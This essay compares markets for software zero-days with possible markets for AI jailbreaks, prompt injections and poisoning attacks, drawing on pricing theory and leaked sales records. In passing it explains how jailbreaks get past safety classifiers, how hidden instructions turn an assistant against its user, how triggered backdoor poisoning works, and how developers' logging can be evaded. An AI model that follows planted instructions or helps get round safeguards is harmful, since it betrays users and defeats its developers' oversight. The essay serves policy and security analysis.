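# Will markets for AI jailbreaks and exploits resemble markets for software zero-days?

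## What zero-days, jailbreaks and poisoning attacks are, and how flaws are sold

Some mistakes in software let an outsider read what is on a device or take control of it. According to Segal's policy brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Using Incentives to Shape the Zero-Day Market*, people have traded knowledge of such mistakes for almost as long as software has existed. The buyers include the companies that made the software, intelligence agencies and criminals. AI models also have weaknesses. A user can use prompts to get past a model's safeguards, a stranger can plant instructions in a web page that an AI assistant will read, and someone with access to a model's training material can tamper with what it learns. Knowledge of these weaknesses could in principle be sold too.

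### Flaws in software

A vulnerability, or bug, is a weakness in a program or a piece of hardware. Security researchers call it a zero-day when the company that makes the product (the vendor) does not know about it and so has had zero days to fix it. They also use the word for a working attack built on such a weakness.

An exploit is the code or procedure that turns a flaw into access or control. In the office building, it is a way of pulling the handle that opens the door every time without making noise. For *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study of how the United States and China acquire exploits, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) interviewed about thirty people around the trade. She explains that a finder has to establish whether the bug does anything useful, whether the attack works reliably or might alert the target, and whether it works on one version of the product or several. For a widely used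 product, developing an exploit may take six to eighteen months of full-time engineering, during which the vendor may find and fix the same bug.

Modern systems have several layers of defence, so attackers combine exploits into an exploit chain to take over a device. DeSombre Bernsen found that by 2025 attackers often needed a chain to achieve anything against an up-to-date business system. The exploits in a chain can come from different people. A firm that has two of the three exploits it needs can buy the third, which is one reason the trade has room for brokers, who buy exploits from finders and resell them.

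Most attacks don't need a zero-day because, as Segal points out, attackers mostly rely on publicly known flaws in machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Zero-days matter for attacking targets that keep their software up to date.

### Flaws in AI models

An AI model learns its behaviour from data, and its flaws can rarely be fixed by correcting a line of code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. Some attackers control only their own questions to the model. Others control outside material that the model reads while it works, or part of the data it learned from.

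A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it past its safeguards. The attacker is a user, and needs to control only the prompts. Suppose a school offers a homework helper that explains grammar but declines to write essays, and a pupil finds a phrasing that gets it to write them. The jailbreak is narrow, meaning it unlocks a single specific behaviour, if the phrasing works only for essays about one novel, and universal if it works for most essays in any subject. Governments worry about jailbreaks in domains such as cyberattacks, and each study sets its own threshold for how many harmful requests a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal.

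Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, and some also run safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifier and produce only harmless material. This means two jailbreaks may differ enormously in value to a buyer. The industry has no agreed scale for comparing them, as Anthropic noted when it published a draft of one.

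In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, making the system act against its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to compare apartments, when one landlord has hidden an instruction in the listing to pick that apartment whatever the user prefers. In a more harmful example from the same page, an assistant with access to a user's mailbox reads an attacker's email and sends the attacker the user's bank statements. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker never converses with the system.

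Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in what a model learns from to change its later behaviour. For example, a pizzeria owner who knows that a restaurant guide will train its recommendation model on public reviews could post several hundred fake ones. The owner could also write the reviews so that the model behaves normally until a user mentions an anniversary, and only then recommends the pizzeria. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack with this kind of trigger backdoor poisoning. Researchers also use "poisoning" to describe planting material in a reference collection that a trained model consults, which differs little from prompt injection.

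A software exploit gives its holder access to someone else's device. A jailbreak instead gets a model to provide help that its developer would otherwise withhold, and any harm to a victim comes later, when the user acts on that help. Prompt injection is much closer to a software exploit, since it makes a person's own AI assistant act against them and can reach their files and accounts.

### Three outlets for a software flaw

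Someone who finds a zero-day can sell it in three markets. Zrahia (2024), in *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs*, follows earlier work from RAND, an American research institute, in calling them the white market, which is legal and open, the grey market, which is legal but anonymous, and the black market, which is illegal. Segal also distinguishes them by whether the software's vendor learns of the flaw. The vendor learns of it at once in the white market, may learn of it eventually in the grey market, after others have used it, and never learns of it in the black market.

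Researchers can sell flaws openly through a vendor's bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report them. Because the vendor wants to fix the flaw, a simple demonstration that it is real is often enough. Grey- and black-market buyers expect a finished, reliable attack, which takes much more work. The bounty hunter gives up the flaw in return for the payment, and Zrahia observes that its value in this market drops to zero once the vendor releases a patch and the details become public. Bounty platforms also reward only the first person to report a given bug, so anyone who reports it later has done the same work for nothing. Some intermediaries also bring flaws to vendors. The Zero Day Initiative, for example, buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the vendor with a deadline for fixing them.

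In China, telling a vendor about a flaw so it can be fixed can also give that flaw to an intelligence service. Chinese law gives the state first access to zero-days, according to *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future.

The second outlet is a broker or a government contractor. The final customers are mostly intelligence services, armed forces and police, and they want secret access that lasts. According to *The zero-day market*, a report by the cryptocurrency news outlet ForkLog, customers pay for a period of covert access before anyone detects it, and brokers preserve that period by not telling the vendor about the flaw. These buyers pay far more than most bounties do. The finder typically signs a confidentiality agreement and often agrees to an exclusive sale, promising not to sell or disclose the flaw to anyone else. The finder therefore gives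 up public credit and usually any say over what happens to the flaw.

Few finders can sell to a government directly. DeSombre Bernsen found that a seller needs an existing contract or a personal acquaintance with the right official, and that hackers abroad without such connections normally go through middlemen, who may sell to further middlemen. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) distinguishes brokers, who tend to pass on a single component, from resellers, who package a complete intrusion product with training and technical support. Both depend on reputation and word of mouth. Government buyers know that they are paying steep mark-ups but often do not know who found the bug, and the finder cannot tell how many governments now have it. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs* recounts how a 2015 leak exposed the records of Hacking Team, an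 Italian client of the broker Desautels. He learned that it had been supplying oppressive governments, and he stopped brokering because he could not tell who he was really selling to.

The third outlet is the criminal market, where buyers seek to profit from theft, extortion or fraud. Sellers go there because it pays more than a bounty, or sometimes to hurt the company that makes or uses the software, as an analyst of the criminal underground explains in Dark Reading's *How the shady zero day sales game is evolving*. They give up legal protection, including any remedy against a buyer who cheats them. Buyers can't count on exclusivity, since criminals often sell the same flaw to several customers. The black market in zero-days is also smaller than its reputation suggests. Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows* quotes a RAND researcher as saying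 that only a very small portion of black markets deals in zero-days, because known flaws work well enough for ordinary cybercrime.

Exploits can pass from one outlet to another. In March 2026 Google's threat researchers observed attackers using Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. According to ForkLog, a US defence contractor most likely wrote the code and brokers later resold it. It ended up with hackers who planted it on fake cryptocurrency sites to steal from visitors' wallets.

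### Where the attack runs

A phone exploit runs on the victim's phone, which the vendor does not monitor. A finder can build and test the attack on a phone bought in a shop, and a customer can use it on a target, without any trace reaching the vendor. Roberts and colleagues note that buyers prize this stealth. The vendor learns of the flaw when its own engineers find it, when someone reports it or when a researcher catches an attack in progress. It must then write a patch, which protects only the phones on which people install it. That is why, in Zrahia's analysis, exploit code keeps some value on the black market even after the flaw is public.

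A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. Every attempt to jailbreak it passes through those servers as text, including the failed ones. The developer can keep a record, search it later and change the safeguards for every user at once. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over its traffic after the fact to look for jailbreaks, and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of them. OpenAI writes that its monitors can catch people testing prompt injections on its platform before they use them on anyone.

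Events in June 2026 showed how far this control goes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. By June 30 it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and access returned the next day. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that month that the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute. Whatever its severity, Anthropic could withdraw the model from every user far faster than a phone maker could recall a flawed phone.

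The contrast has limits, because a developer may have the text of a jailbreak on its servers without recognising it. A careful user whose technique draws little attention may go unnoticed among many ordinary conversations. The fix is also less precise than a software patch. Anthropic's new classifier made Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests, and the company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A developer can therefore block one technique quickly while the model remains vulnerable to others.

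Developers cannot see when users jailbreak open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can also retrain these models to stop refusing requests, so they have less reason to pay for a jailbreak. In a poisoning attack, the planted material may be publicly visible, but once a model has learned from it, deleting the material does not remove its influence. The developer may have to retrain the model or use approximate methods to undo that influence.

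### Six features to compare

Markets for AI jailbreaks and exploits could resemble the zero-day market in some ways but not others, so we compare them on six measures that cover most of what makes the zero-day trade distinctive.

| Feature | What to compare | The zero-day market |
|---|---|---|
| Price level | What buyers pay for one flaw | From a few hundred dollars to several million |
| Exclusivity | Whether a seller can promise sole possession and a buyer can rely on it | Sellers often promise it; buyers cannot verify it |
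| Lifetime | How long a flaw stays usable before discovery or repair | Often years |
| Role of middlemen | Whether finders need brokers to reach buyers | Large outside the bounties, sometimes with several brokers in a row |
| Main buyers | Whose money sustains the trade | Vendors for fixes, governments for secret access |
| Secrecy | Whether the parties can hide the flaw, the deal and the use | High outside the bounties |

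Research on zero-days defines lifetime and exclusivity fairly precisely. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 presentation of RAND's findings, Ablon defines longevity as the time a flaw remains undiscovered and undisclosed to the public. She defines the collision rate as the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. Such independent discovery (rediscovery) can end a buyer's exclusivity even if the seller keeps the agreement. RAND found an average lifetime of about seven years, a figure that CFR's *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* repeats with a warning that lifetimes vary widely. That average may overstate how long today's exploits last, since ForkLog reports that faster updates from Apple and Google have shortened their useful lives. DeSombre Bernsen also finds that collisions are becoming more common. When one occurs, the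 buyer has only the seller's word that someone else found the bug independently and that the seller did not sell it twice.

There is less evidence about buyers. Google attributed around half of the zero-days it found in real attacks in 2023 and 2024 to commercial vendors with government customers, but that count includes only detected attacks. Secrecy also makes the market's other features hard to measure. Software vendors publish their bounties and some brokers publish price lists, but these are offers, not completed sales. The prices governments pay usually become public only through leaks, court cases or officials' indiscretions.

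## Economic theory: what sets the price of a secret flaw

Economic theory can show which facts about a flaw would make it expensive or cheap, and why someone selling a valuable flaw may still struggle to get paid for it. It can't supply the actual prices, which remain secret.

### What a flaw is worth to one buyer

Suppose a buyer can have a flaw all to itself. Call B the benefit it brings in a year, measured against the buyer's next best tool. An exploit that reads a suspect's messages has a small B for a police force that can get the same messages from the phone company with a court order. The benefit stops when the vendor fixes the flaw, or when somebody else finds it and spoils it. Let f be the yearly rate of fixing, and d the yearly rate at which rediscovery destroys the flaw's value. A rate of 1 means once a year on average, and a rate of 12 means once a month. Finally, let r be the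 discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the buyer marks down money that arrives later. The flaw is then worth about

V = B / (r + f + d)

The formula holds if the rates stay constant. The chance that the flaw still works after t years is e^(−(f+d)t), and a dollar of benefit at that point is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. Multiplying B by both terms and adding up the results over all future time gives the formula. On average, the flaw lasts 1/(f + d) years.

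The figures below are illustrative, apart from the seven-year lifetime, which is RAND's average for zero-days. They all use a discount rate of 0.1.

| Case | B | f + d | Most a buyer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw lasts seven years on average | $1 million | 1/7 | about $4.1 million |
| Flaw lasts a year | $1 million | 1 | about $909,000 |
| Flaw lasts a month | $1 million | 12 | about $83,000 |
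| Flaw lasts a month, and a free substitute supplies 80% of the benefit | $200,000 | 12 | about $16,500 |
| As above, but anyone can find such a flaw for $300 | $200,000 | 12 | $300 |

The discount rate matters only for flaws that last. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, gives 3% to 12% as the standard range. Raising the rate from the bottom to the top of that range lowers the value of the seven-year flaw from about $5.8 million to $3.8 million, but changes the value of the one-month flaw by less than 1%.

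Practitioners weigh similar factors when they price flaws, but without a formula. Miller (2007), in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, lists a dozen questions that affect an exploit's value, some of which he had heard from buyers. Several concern B, such as how many people use the program and how reliably the attack works. Others concern d, and he treats the difficulty of finding a flaw as a rough measure of how long it will be before someone else finds it. Miller also notes that a flaw's value can fall from very high to almost nothing in an instant. The formula assumes this kind of sudden drop, which fits a jailbreak of a hosted model better than a software flaw, because a software flaw keeps some value until users install the patch.

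The formula fits some jailbreak buyers badly because it assumes a steady flow of benefit. That assumption suits an intelligence service that wants to read a phone for months, but someone who wants a model's help with one forbidden task may need the jailbreak only for an afternoon and can keep the answers afterwards. That buyer hardly cares whether the jailbreak will still work next month, so a short lifetime lowers the price less than the table suggests.

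### Substitutes and the cost of finding another

V is the most a flaw is worth to a buyer, but the price can be much lower. A sensible buyer won't pay more than it would cost to find an equivalent flaw themselves, including the cost of delay and failed attempts. The seller won't accept less than the best rival offer. Where the price falls between those limits depends on bargaining and the number of sellers.

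Scarcity keeps zero-day prices up. Geer and Callas (2017), in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, quote RAND's judgement that labour accounts for less than half of an exploit's cost, and that most of the cost reflects the exploit's value and the lack of supply. When several people can supply the same exploit, scarcity no longer keeps its price up, because an extra copy costs nothing to make. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) reports that in December 2005 two or three competing Russian groups were apparently selling an exploit for a flaw in how Windows displays images, at $4,000 a copy. The flaw was serious enough for Microsoft to release a patch outside its normal schedule. Miller's list of estimates from about the same time includes $50,000 for an exploit against Windows Vista. Competition may not explain the whole gap, because the buyers may also have differed.

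*What Is a Bug Worth?*, an online guide to exploit pricing, points out that a substitute for a flaw doesn't have to be another flaw. Ransomware gangs want access to a victim's network, and they don't care whether it comes from a stolen password, a known flaw that the victim has failed to patch, or a zero-day. For a jailbreak, the substitutes include open-weight models, hosted models with weaker safeguards, and search engines. The benefit of jailbreaking a particular model is therefore the gap in capability between that model and the best one the buyer can already use freely. The gap widens when a developer releases a much stronger model and narrows as open-weight models catch up. Experiments can measure how good the substitutes are.

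### How use shortens a flaw's life

So far f has been a fixed number, but the flaw's owner can affect it. Rescorla thought that defenders most likely learn of a secret flaw held by attackers when someone uses it against a system with an alert operator. Each use therefore risks ending the flaw's useful life.

Suppose the owner uses the flaw u times a year, each use is worth b dollars, and each has a probability k of leading to a fix. Write f₀ for the rate at which the vendor would have fixed the flaw anyway. Then

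V = ub / (r + f₀ + d + uk)

Suppose a flaw is used 1,000 times a year, each use is worth $1,000, r is 0.1, and f₀ + d is 1. If one use in 10,000 leads to a fix, the flaw is worth about $833,000, and doubling the use raises that to about $1.54 million. If one use in 100 leads to a fix, the flaw is worth about $90,000, and doubling the use adds less than $5,000. In this second case, the value can't exceed b/k, or $100,000, no matter how often the owner uses the flaw, because the owner gets at most 100 uses on average before the fix.

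A phone exploit is closer to the low-risk case. For a jailbreak of a hosted model, k can be much higher because the developer can log each use, but logging raises k only if the developer recognises the attack. The best customers for such a jailbreak would be people with a few very valuable requests. If a seller supplies ten customers, each customer's uses shorten the jailbreak's life for the other nine.

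### Selling a secret

A flaw can be very valuable to a buyer and still be hard to sell. Miller, who had spent five years at the US National Security Agency, described his attempts to sell two exploits. Much of his trouble came from selling information. A buyer wants to see that the attack works before paying, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general in the 1960s.

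Even a description of a flaw can reveal too much. If the seller says which version of a program introduced the flaw, the buyer can look for the mistake by comparing that version with the previous one. Miller suggested meeting in person. The buyer would use its own discs to install the software on the seller's computer, and the seller would attack it over a cable and then take the computer home. He admitted that this was slow and expensive, and that the seller could still cheat by tampering with the hardware.

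In July 2006 Miller offered the US government an exploit for a common Linux program, through a friend's company that took 10%. One organisation offered $10,000. Another agreed to $80,000, provided the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and Miller handed it over for testing. Two weeks later he had neither an answer nor any money. He posted a hash of the exploit, a short fingerprint of the file, to a public mailing list so that he could later prove he had held it without revealing its contents. He then settled for $50,000 with no conditions. The buyer had agreed to $80,000 so quickly that Miller suspected he had asked too little, and he thought he might have mispriced the exploit by a factor of ten or more. His second sale, of a PowerPoint flaw discovered by an acquaintance, fell through. He had agreed on $12,000 with a security company when he learned that Microsoft had patched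 the flaw, 24 days after its discovery.

Doubts about quality can stop a market altogether. The economist George Akerlof showed this for used cars, where sellers know which ones are "lemons" and buyers don't. Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, restate the argument with numbers. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, owners will sell for any price above an item's quality, and buyers will pay up to one and a half times its quality. If buyers could see the quality, everything would sell. If they can't, only owners of items with quality below p will sell at price p. The average quality on offer is then p/2, so buyers will pay at most 3p/4, which is less than p. This holds at every price, so nobody trades.

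Herley and Florêncio applied the argument to chat channels where criminals sold stolen card numbers. These channels were full of "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing. In one of their illustrations, a card number costs $3.50, a genuine one yields $35 of fraud, and buyers insist on doubling their money on average, which implies that 80% of the numbers on offer are worthless. Criminals who deal repeatedly with partners they trust avoid this loss, so Herley and Florêncio expected the valuable trade to happen inside closed groups, leaving the public channels to newcomers, cheats, and people selling goods they couldn't use themselves.

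Jailbreaks share some of these problems. A buyer can learn within minutes of delivery whether a prompt gets past the safeguards, which is quicker than testing most exploits. But the buyer can't see how many other people have the prompt or how soon the developer will notice it. Many buyers also can't tell whether the dangerous answers are correct, because the people who most need a model's help are the least able to check its answers.

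Buyers also risk the seller selling the secret again. A seller who promises exclusivity still knows it, and Miller saw no good way for a buyer to prove a breach. He quotes Dave Aitel, whose company bought flaws: "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not."

Exploit traders have partial solutions to these problems. Brokers trade repeatedly, so one who steals from finders or resells exploits sold as exclusive will lose business. They can also vouch for each side to the other. Two former brokers cited in *What Is a Bug Worth?* put the usual commission at about 15 to 17%. A buyer can also pay in instalments and stop when the vendor fixes the flaw. This moves the risks f and d onto the seller, who then has a reason not to resell, because each extra user makes an earlier fix more likely. A finder whose buyer takes the exploit without paying can publish it and make it worthless to both, a threat that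 Miller compares to mutually assured destruction.

These safeguards work less well for the seller of a jailbreak that is just a short text prompt. The seller can demonstrate it by letting the buyer choose a request and showing only the model's answer. But the seller could fake the answer, and every honest demonstration leaves the jailbreak in the developer's records. Paying in instalments helps little if the flaw lasts only a month. Exploit buyers have a reason to stay on good terms with their supplier, because exploits need upkeep as the target software changes. *What Is a Bug Worth?* credits the researcher Mark Dowd with the insight that an exploit its owner can't maintain is a depreciating asset. But someone who buys a working prompt can reword it and resell it the same day, and the original seller would struggle to prove where it came from. Some jailbreaks are long procedures that take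 more skill to copy, and the exploit trade's methods would suit those better.

A seller can also keep the prompt secret, run customers' requests and return only the answers. This hides the prompt from customers but not from the model's developer, and customers have to reveal their requests to a stranger. If jailbreaks are as easy to copy as they look, sellers should in theory do better by selling access to a jailbroken model than by selling the jailbreak itself.

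### Designs for a better market

Economists and computer scientists have proposed ways of organising the trade so that it improves security. Rainer Böhme compared cyber-insurance with four other proposals in a survey that both Miller and Financial Cryptography describe. In a bug challenge, the vendor offers a reward to anyone who can break its product. A bug auction refines this by changing the reward over time, and Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, used auction theory to tune it. Vulnerability brokers, in Böhme's sense, buy flaws and share them with subscribers who pay for protection. An exploit derivative is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a given product suffers a security failure, so its price reflects traders' views of the product's security.

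Böhme preferred derivatives and insurance. Derivatives give the more timely signal, and insurance costs more to arrange. A researcher could buy contracts on a product, publish the flaw, and profit from the contracts without ever showing the flaw to a buyer. That would avoid the inspection problem, although Miller expected other traders to copy any well-known researcher who started buying. Contracts on jailbreaks would be hard to settle, because traders need an event that everyone recognises and the industry has no agreed scale of jailbreak severity. Bug challenges look easier to adapt to jailbreaks. If a developer offers a large reward for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims it, that is some evidence that such jailbreaks are expensive to find, provided that capable people tried.

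Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, asked whether a market would help at all. In their model a well-meaning researcher and a hacker race to find one flaw, and each has some chance of finding it without effort. They compare four arrangements:

- Researchers report flaws unpaid to a public body, which warns everyone.
- An unregulated broker pays researchers and warns only its subscribers.
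- A regulated broker does the same but may not leak what it buys.
- A public body pays researchers and warns everyone for free.

Users are almost always worse off with the unregulated broker than with no market. It gains by leaking flaws after its subscribers have protected themselves, because attacks on everyone else make a subscription more valuable. The regulated broker does better than unpaid reporting only when few people would find flaws without being paid. The public buyer does best because its rewards draw researchers into the race to find flaws, which discourages the hacker, and because no one is excluded by a fee. In every version, the ideal reward falls as flaws become easier to find and eventually reaches zero.

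That last result implies that there is little reason to pay for each jailbreak if users constantly find them by accident and post them for fun. But the model assumes a single flaw, so whoever finds it first wins. If there are many flaws, a hacker who loses the race to find one starts looking for another, so paying the researcher does much less good.

### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Security researchers have argued for two decades about how many flaws there are. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2014) explains that fixing a flaw removes a real share of what attackers could find if flaws are sparse, but attackers can find others if flaws are plentiful, which he thought more likely. Dan Geer took the opposite view that year in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, his keynote at the Black Hat conference. He argued that the US government could buy every flaw on the world market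 by offering ten times any competing bid, and then publish them all. In the text kept in the *Dailydave mailing list archives*, he reasons that removing one flaw from six is a clear improvement, while removing one from six thousand has no detectable value. He believed that flaws were scarce enough for the plan to work.

Rescorla had tried to answer the question using 1,391 flaws from a public database. He worked out when each had entered its program and looked for a slowdown in discoveries as the programs aged, which would suggest that researchers were using up the supply. He found only weak signs of one. The analysis most favourable to depletion gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years, equivalent to a discovery rate of roughly 0.28 a year in the pricing formula. He couldn't rule out that there was no depletion at all, in which case two people would almost never find the same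 flaw.

Rescorla concluded from this that disclosure might cause more break-ins than it prevents. Publishing a flaw tells every attacker about it while many users have yet to install the patch, whereas a flaw that nobody else finds does no harm. On a mailing list in 2004, one reader objected that in his experience researchers tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Miller's loss of his PowerPoint sale to a patch may also be evidence that others find the same bugs. Rescorla's conclusion applies much less to hosted models, because a developer's fix protects everyone at once.

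Errata Security's blog post *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Flaws may be sparse in a few heavily studied programs, such as the Chrome browser, but there is an enormous and fast-changing amount of other code. Schneier, quoted in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), makes the related point that flaws are unevenly spread and that removing the easy ones helps a great deal.

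The density of flaws affects price in two ways. When there are many flaws, two finders rarely hit the same one, so d is low and exclusivity lasts. But if the flaws are also easy to find, a buyer can look for another one, so the price can't rise above what that search costs. Zero-days can be both numerous and expensive because each one takes months of skilled work to find.

Whether jailbreaks are sparse or dense depends on what counts as one jailbreak. People can phrase a request in endless ways, so if every successful wording counts, jailbreaks are about as dense as flaws can be, and Geer's plan would be hopeless. But a developer can block many wordings at once, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5. Techniques are surely fewer than wordings, and techniques that defeat a well-guarded model across an entire domain are probably fewer still. Errata Security's distinction seems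 to apply here too. Universal jailbreaks may be sparse for one model in one heavily defended domain, while jailbreaks of some kind may be dense across all models and subjects, with each new release adding more. If so, narrow jailbreaks would be nearly worthless, but a few universal ones could sell for substantial sums while they still worked.

AI may also be changing the answer for software. *The Knowing Machine*, by the security company Empirical Security, argues that AI models have proved that flaws are dense by finding thousands of exploitable zero-days in some of the most carefully audited code in the world. If such searches become cheap, buyers of software flaws will be able to find their own, as jailbreak buyers may already be able to do. Rediscovery could rise too, since people who run similar models on the same code may find the same flaws. Defenders can use the same tools. HackerOne's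 *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which reports on a simulation of the zero-day market built with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that paying for better discovery tools depletes attackers' stockpiles more efficiently than paying bounties. HackerOne sells bounty services, so this finding doesn't promote its own product. Cheap discovery could make the zero-day market more like the one theory predicts for jailbreaks.

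### The missing numbers

The theory doesn't determine the size of any parameter. The same formula gives $4.1 million or $16,500 depending on the assumed lifetime and substitutes, and neither figure applies if finding a flaw costs only $300. Researchers can measure some of the inputs directly, by timing how long it takes to find a jailbreak or comparing a jailbroken model's help with that of a free one. The chance that a given use leads to a fix is harder to learn because the evidence is in developers' private logs. B is the hardest to learn because it depends on what buyers intend to do, and the buyers with the most to gain have the strongest reasons to keep their intentions secret.

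## Records of zero-day sales: leaked contracts, court cases and price lists

Most of what outsiders know about completed zero-day sales comes from sellers who described their own deals, a buyer whose emails leaked, and a criminal conviction. Brokers' advertisements are much easier to find, and people often quote them as if they were sale prices. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an online compilation of about 150 prices, ranks records by reliability to avoid that mistake. AI research agents compiled much of it, and it has errors. It counts some deals that apparently fell through as sales, and it misdates a prison sentence. The ranking is still useful, and the table below adapts it.

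| Kind of record | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court-proved sale | A contractor's manager received $1.3 million for eight stolen components | Stolen goods may sell for less than usual |
| Leaked contracts and emails | Hacking Team bought Flash exploits for $39,000 to $45,000 | They cover one buyer, and some deals may not have closed |
| Seller's own account | Miller received $50,000 for a Linux exploit | It rests on one person's word |
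| Broker's advertised offer | Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for a phone exploit chain | The broker may never have paid it |
| Forum asking price | A seller wanted half a bitcoin, about $30,000, for a firewall exploit | The exploit may be fake or may never sell |

### One seller's account

Miller published the dates of his $50,000 sale as well as the price. He found the Linux flaw in June 2005 and submitted it that November for review by the National Security Agency, his former employer. The review lasted until July 2006, and selling the flaw then took six weeks. After the middleman took 10%, Miller would have had about $45,000. The flaw had evidently kept its value for fifteen months.

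He had little to guide him on price. The estimates he collected ranged from the $500 bounty that the maker of the Firefox browser paid to the $200,000–$250,000 that a government official said "some people" paid. He guessed that the PowerPoint flaw he later tried to sell would bring $50,000 from a government or $20,000 from a company. Offers started at $5,000, and a company that first offered $8,000 eventually agreed to $12,000. In 2005 someone listed an Excel flaw on eBay, and bidding had reached only about $1,200 when eBay removed it.

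Desautels, the broker, told Miller that about five submissions a day produced one or two high-quality deals a month, or roughly one sale per hundred submissions. Known sale prices are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary flaw would fetch.

### What Hacking Team paid

Hacking Team sold spyware to governments and needed exploits to install it on targets' devices. Hackers published its emails in July 2015, and Tsyrklevich's *Hacking Team* (2015) uses them to reconstruct the company's dealings with exploit sellers. The table lists the main dealings. Flash was Adobe's widely used browser add-on for video and games.

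| Exploit and seller | Price | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, October 2013, Vitaliy Toropov | $45,000 | Non-exclusive; $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000 in successive months | Adobe fixed it in April 2015 |
| Flash, January 2014, Toropov | $40,000 | Non-exclusive; $20,000, $10,000 and $10,000 | Still secret when the emails leaked |
| Flash, April 2015, Toropov | $39,000 | Non-exclusive; 60%, 20% and 20% | Fixed within a month; Toropov supplied another one free |
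| Adobe Reader, 2014, Netragard | $80,500, down from $100,000 | Extra $30,000 to support a newer Windows version | Adobe fixed it in May 2015 |
| Windows, from December 2013, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International | $95,000, down from $150,000 | Exclusive; half at once, then four payments of 12.5% | Apparently never completed |
| Firefox, December 2014, same broker | $105,000 exclusive, $84,000 non-exclusive | Still negotiating | Another buyer got it |

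Toropov, a Russian freelancer, charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale, while the Firefox seller wanted only 25% more. This premium roughly indicates how many other customers a seller expects to give up. Toropov's premium implies about two, and Tsyrklevich also concluded that Toropov probably resold his exploits often.

Staged payment served as a warranty. Under a standard contract from Netragard, Desautels's company, the buyer paid for exploits priced above $40,000 in instalments of 50%, 25% and 25%, and owed less if the vendor fixed the flaw before the last instalment. If the instalments fall a month apart and a flaw lasts seven years on average, the seller can expect about 99% of the price. That falls to about 63% if the average life is one month, as it might be for a jailbreak.

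Buyers and sellers still had to trust each other. Hacking Team offered to fly Toropov to Milan to watch a three-day test of his first exploit, but he let the company test it without him. The company appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from an Indian seller. When it bought a second Flash exploit from Toropov, it worried that Adobe would fix both flaws together because they were so similar. Toropov replied that Adobe never looked for similar bugs, and he was right. Adobe fixed the first flaw in April 2015 but missed the second until the leak exposed it.

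Hacking Team also tried to avoid brokers. It believed that firms such as France's VUPEN bought most of their exploits and passed on the cost, so in 2014 it went to a hacking conference in Singapore to recruit researchers directly. One of them, Eugene Ching, founded a company and signed a one-year contract for about $60,000. He delivered a Windows exploit the following April and received a bonus of about $20,000. His year of work cost less than the $95,000 Hacking Team had negotiated for a comparable Windows exploit, but it had to wait months and risked getting nothing.

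These prices come from the lower end of the government market. Many suppliers refused to sell to Hacking Team, a private surveillance company, and others offered it old or overpriced exploits. VUPEN told Hacking Team that good exploits cost about $100,000 each and were not worth selling to its customers for $50,000. Desautels said that an exclusive iPhone exploit could cost more than $1 million.

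Desautels said he quit brokering after the leak showed him who Hacking Team's customers were. But in one of the leaked emails, from March 2015, four months before the leak, he had told the company, "We do understand who your customers are". Tsyrklevich notes that Desautels later restarted the business.

### The Williams case

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager at a US defence contractor that built hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, the broker publicly advertised itself as a reseller to customers including the Russian government. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*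 names the contractor as Trenchant and the broker as Operation Zero, which the US Treasury sanctioned on the day Williams was sentenced.

Williams's contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, but he received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He was promised as much as $500,000 per component and received about $162,500. The contracts combined an initial payment with periodic payments for follow-on support, much the same kind of deal that Hacking Team's suppliers had, even though Williams was selling stolen goods to a foreign broker.

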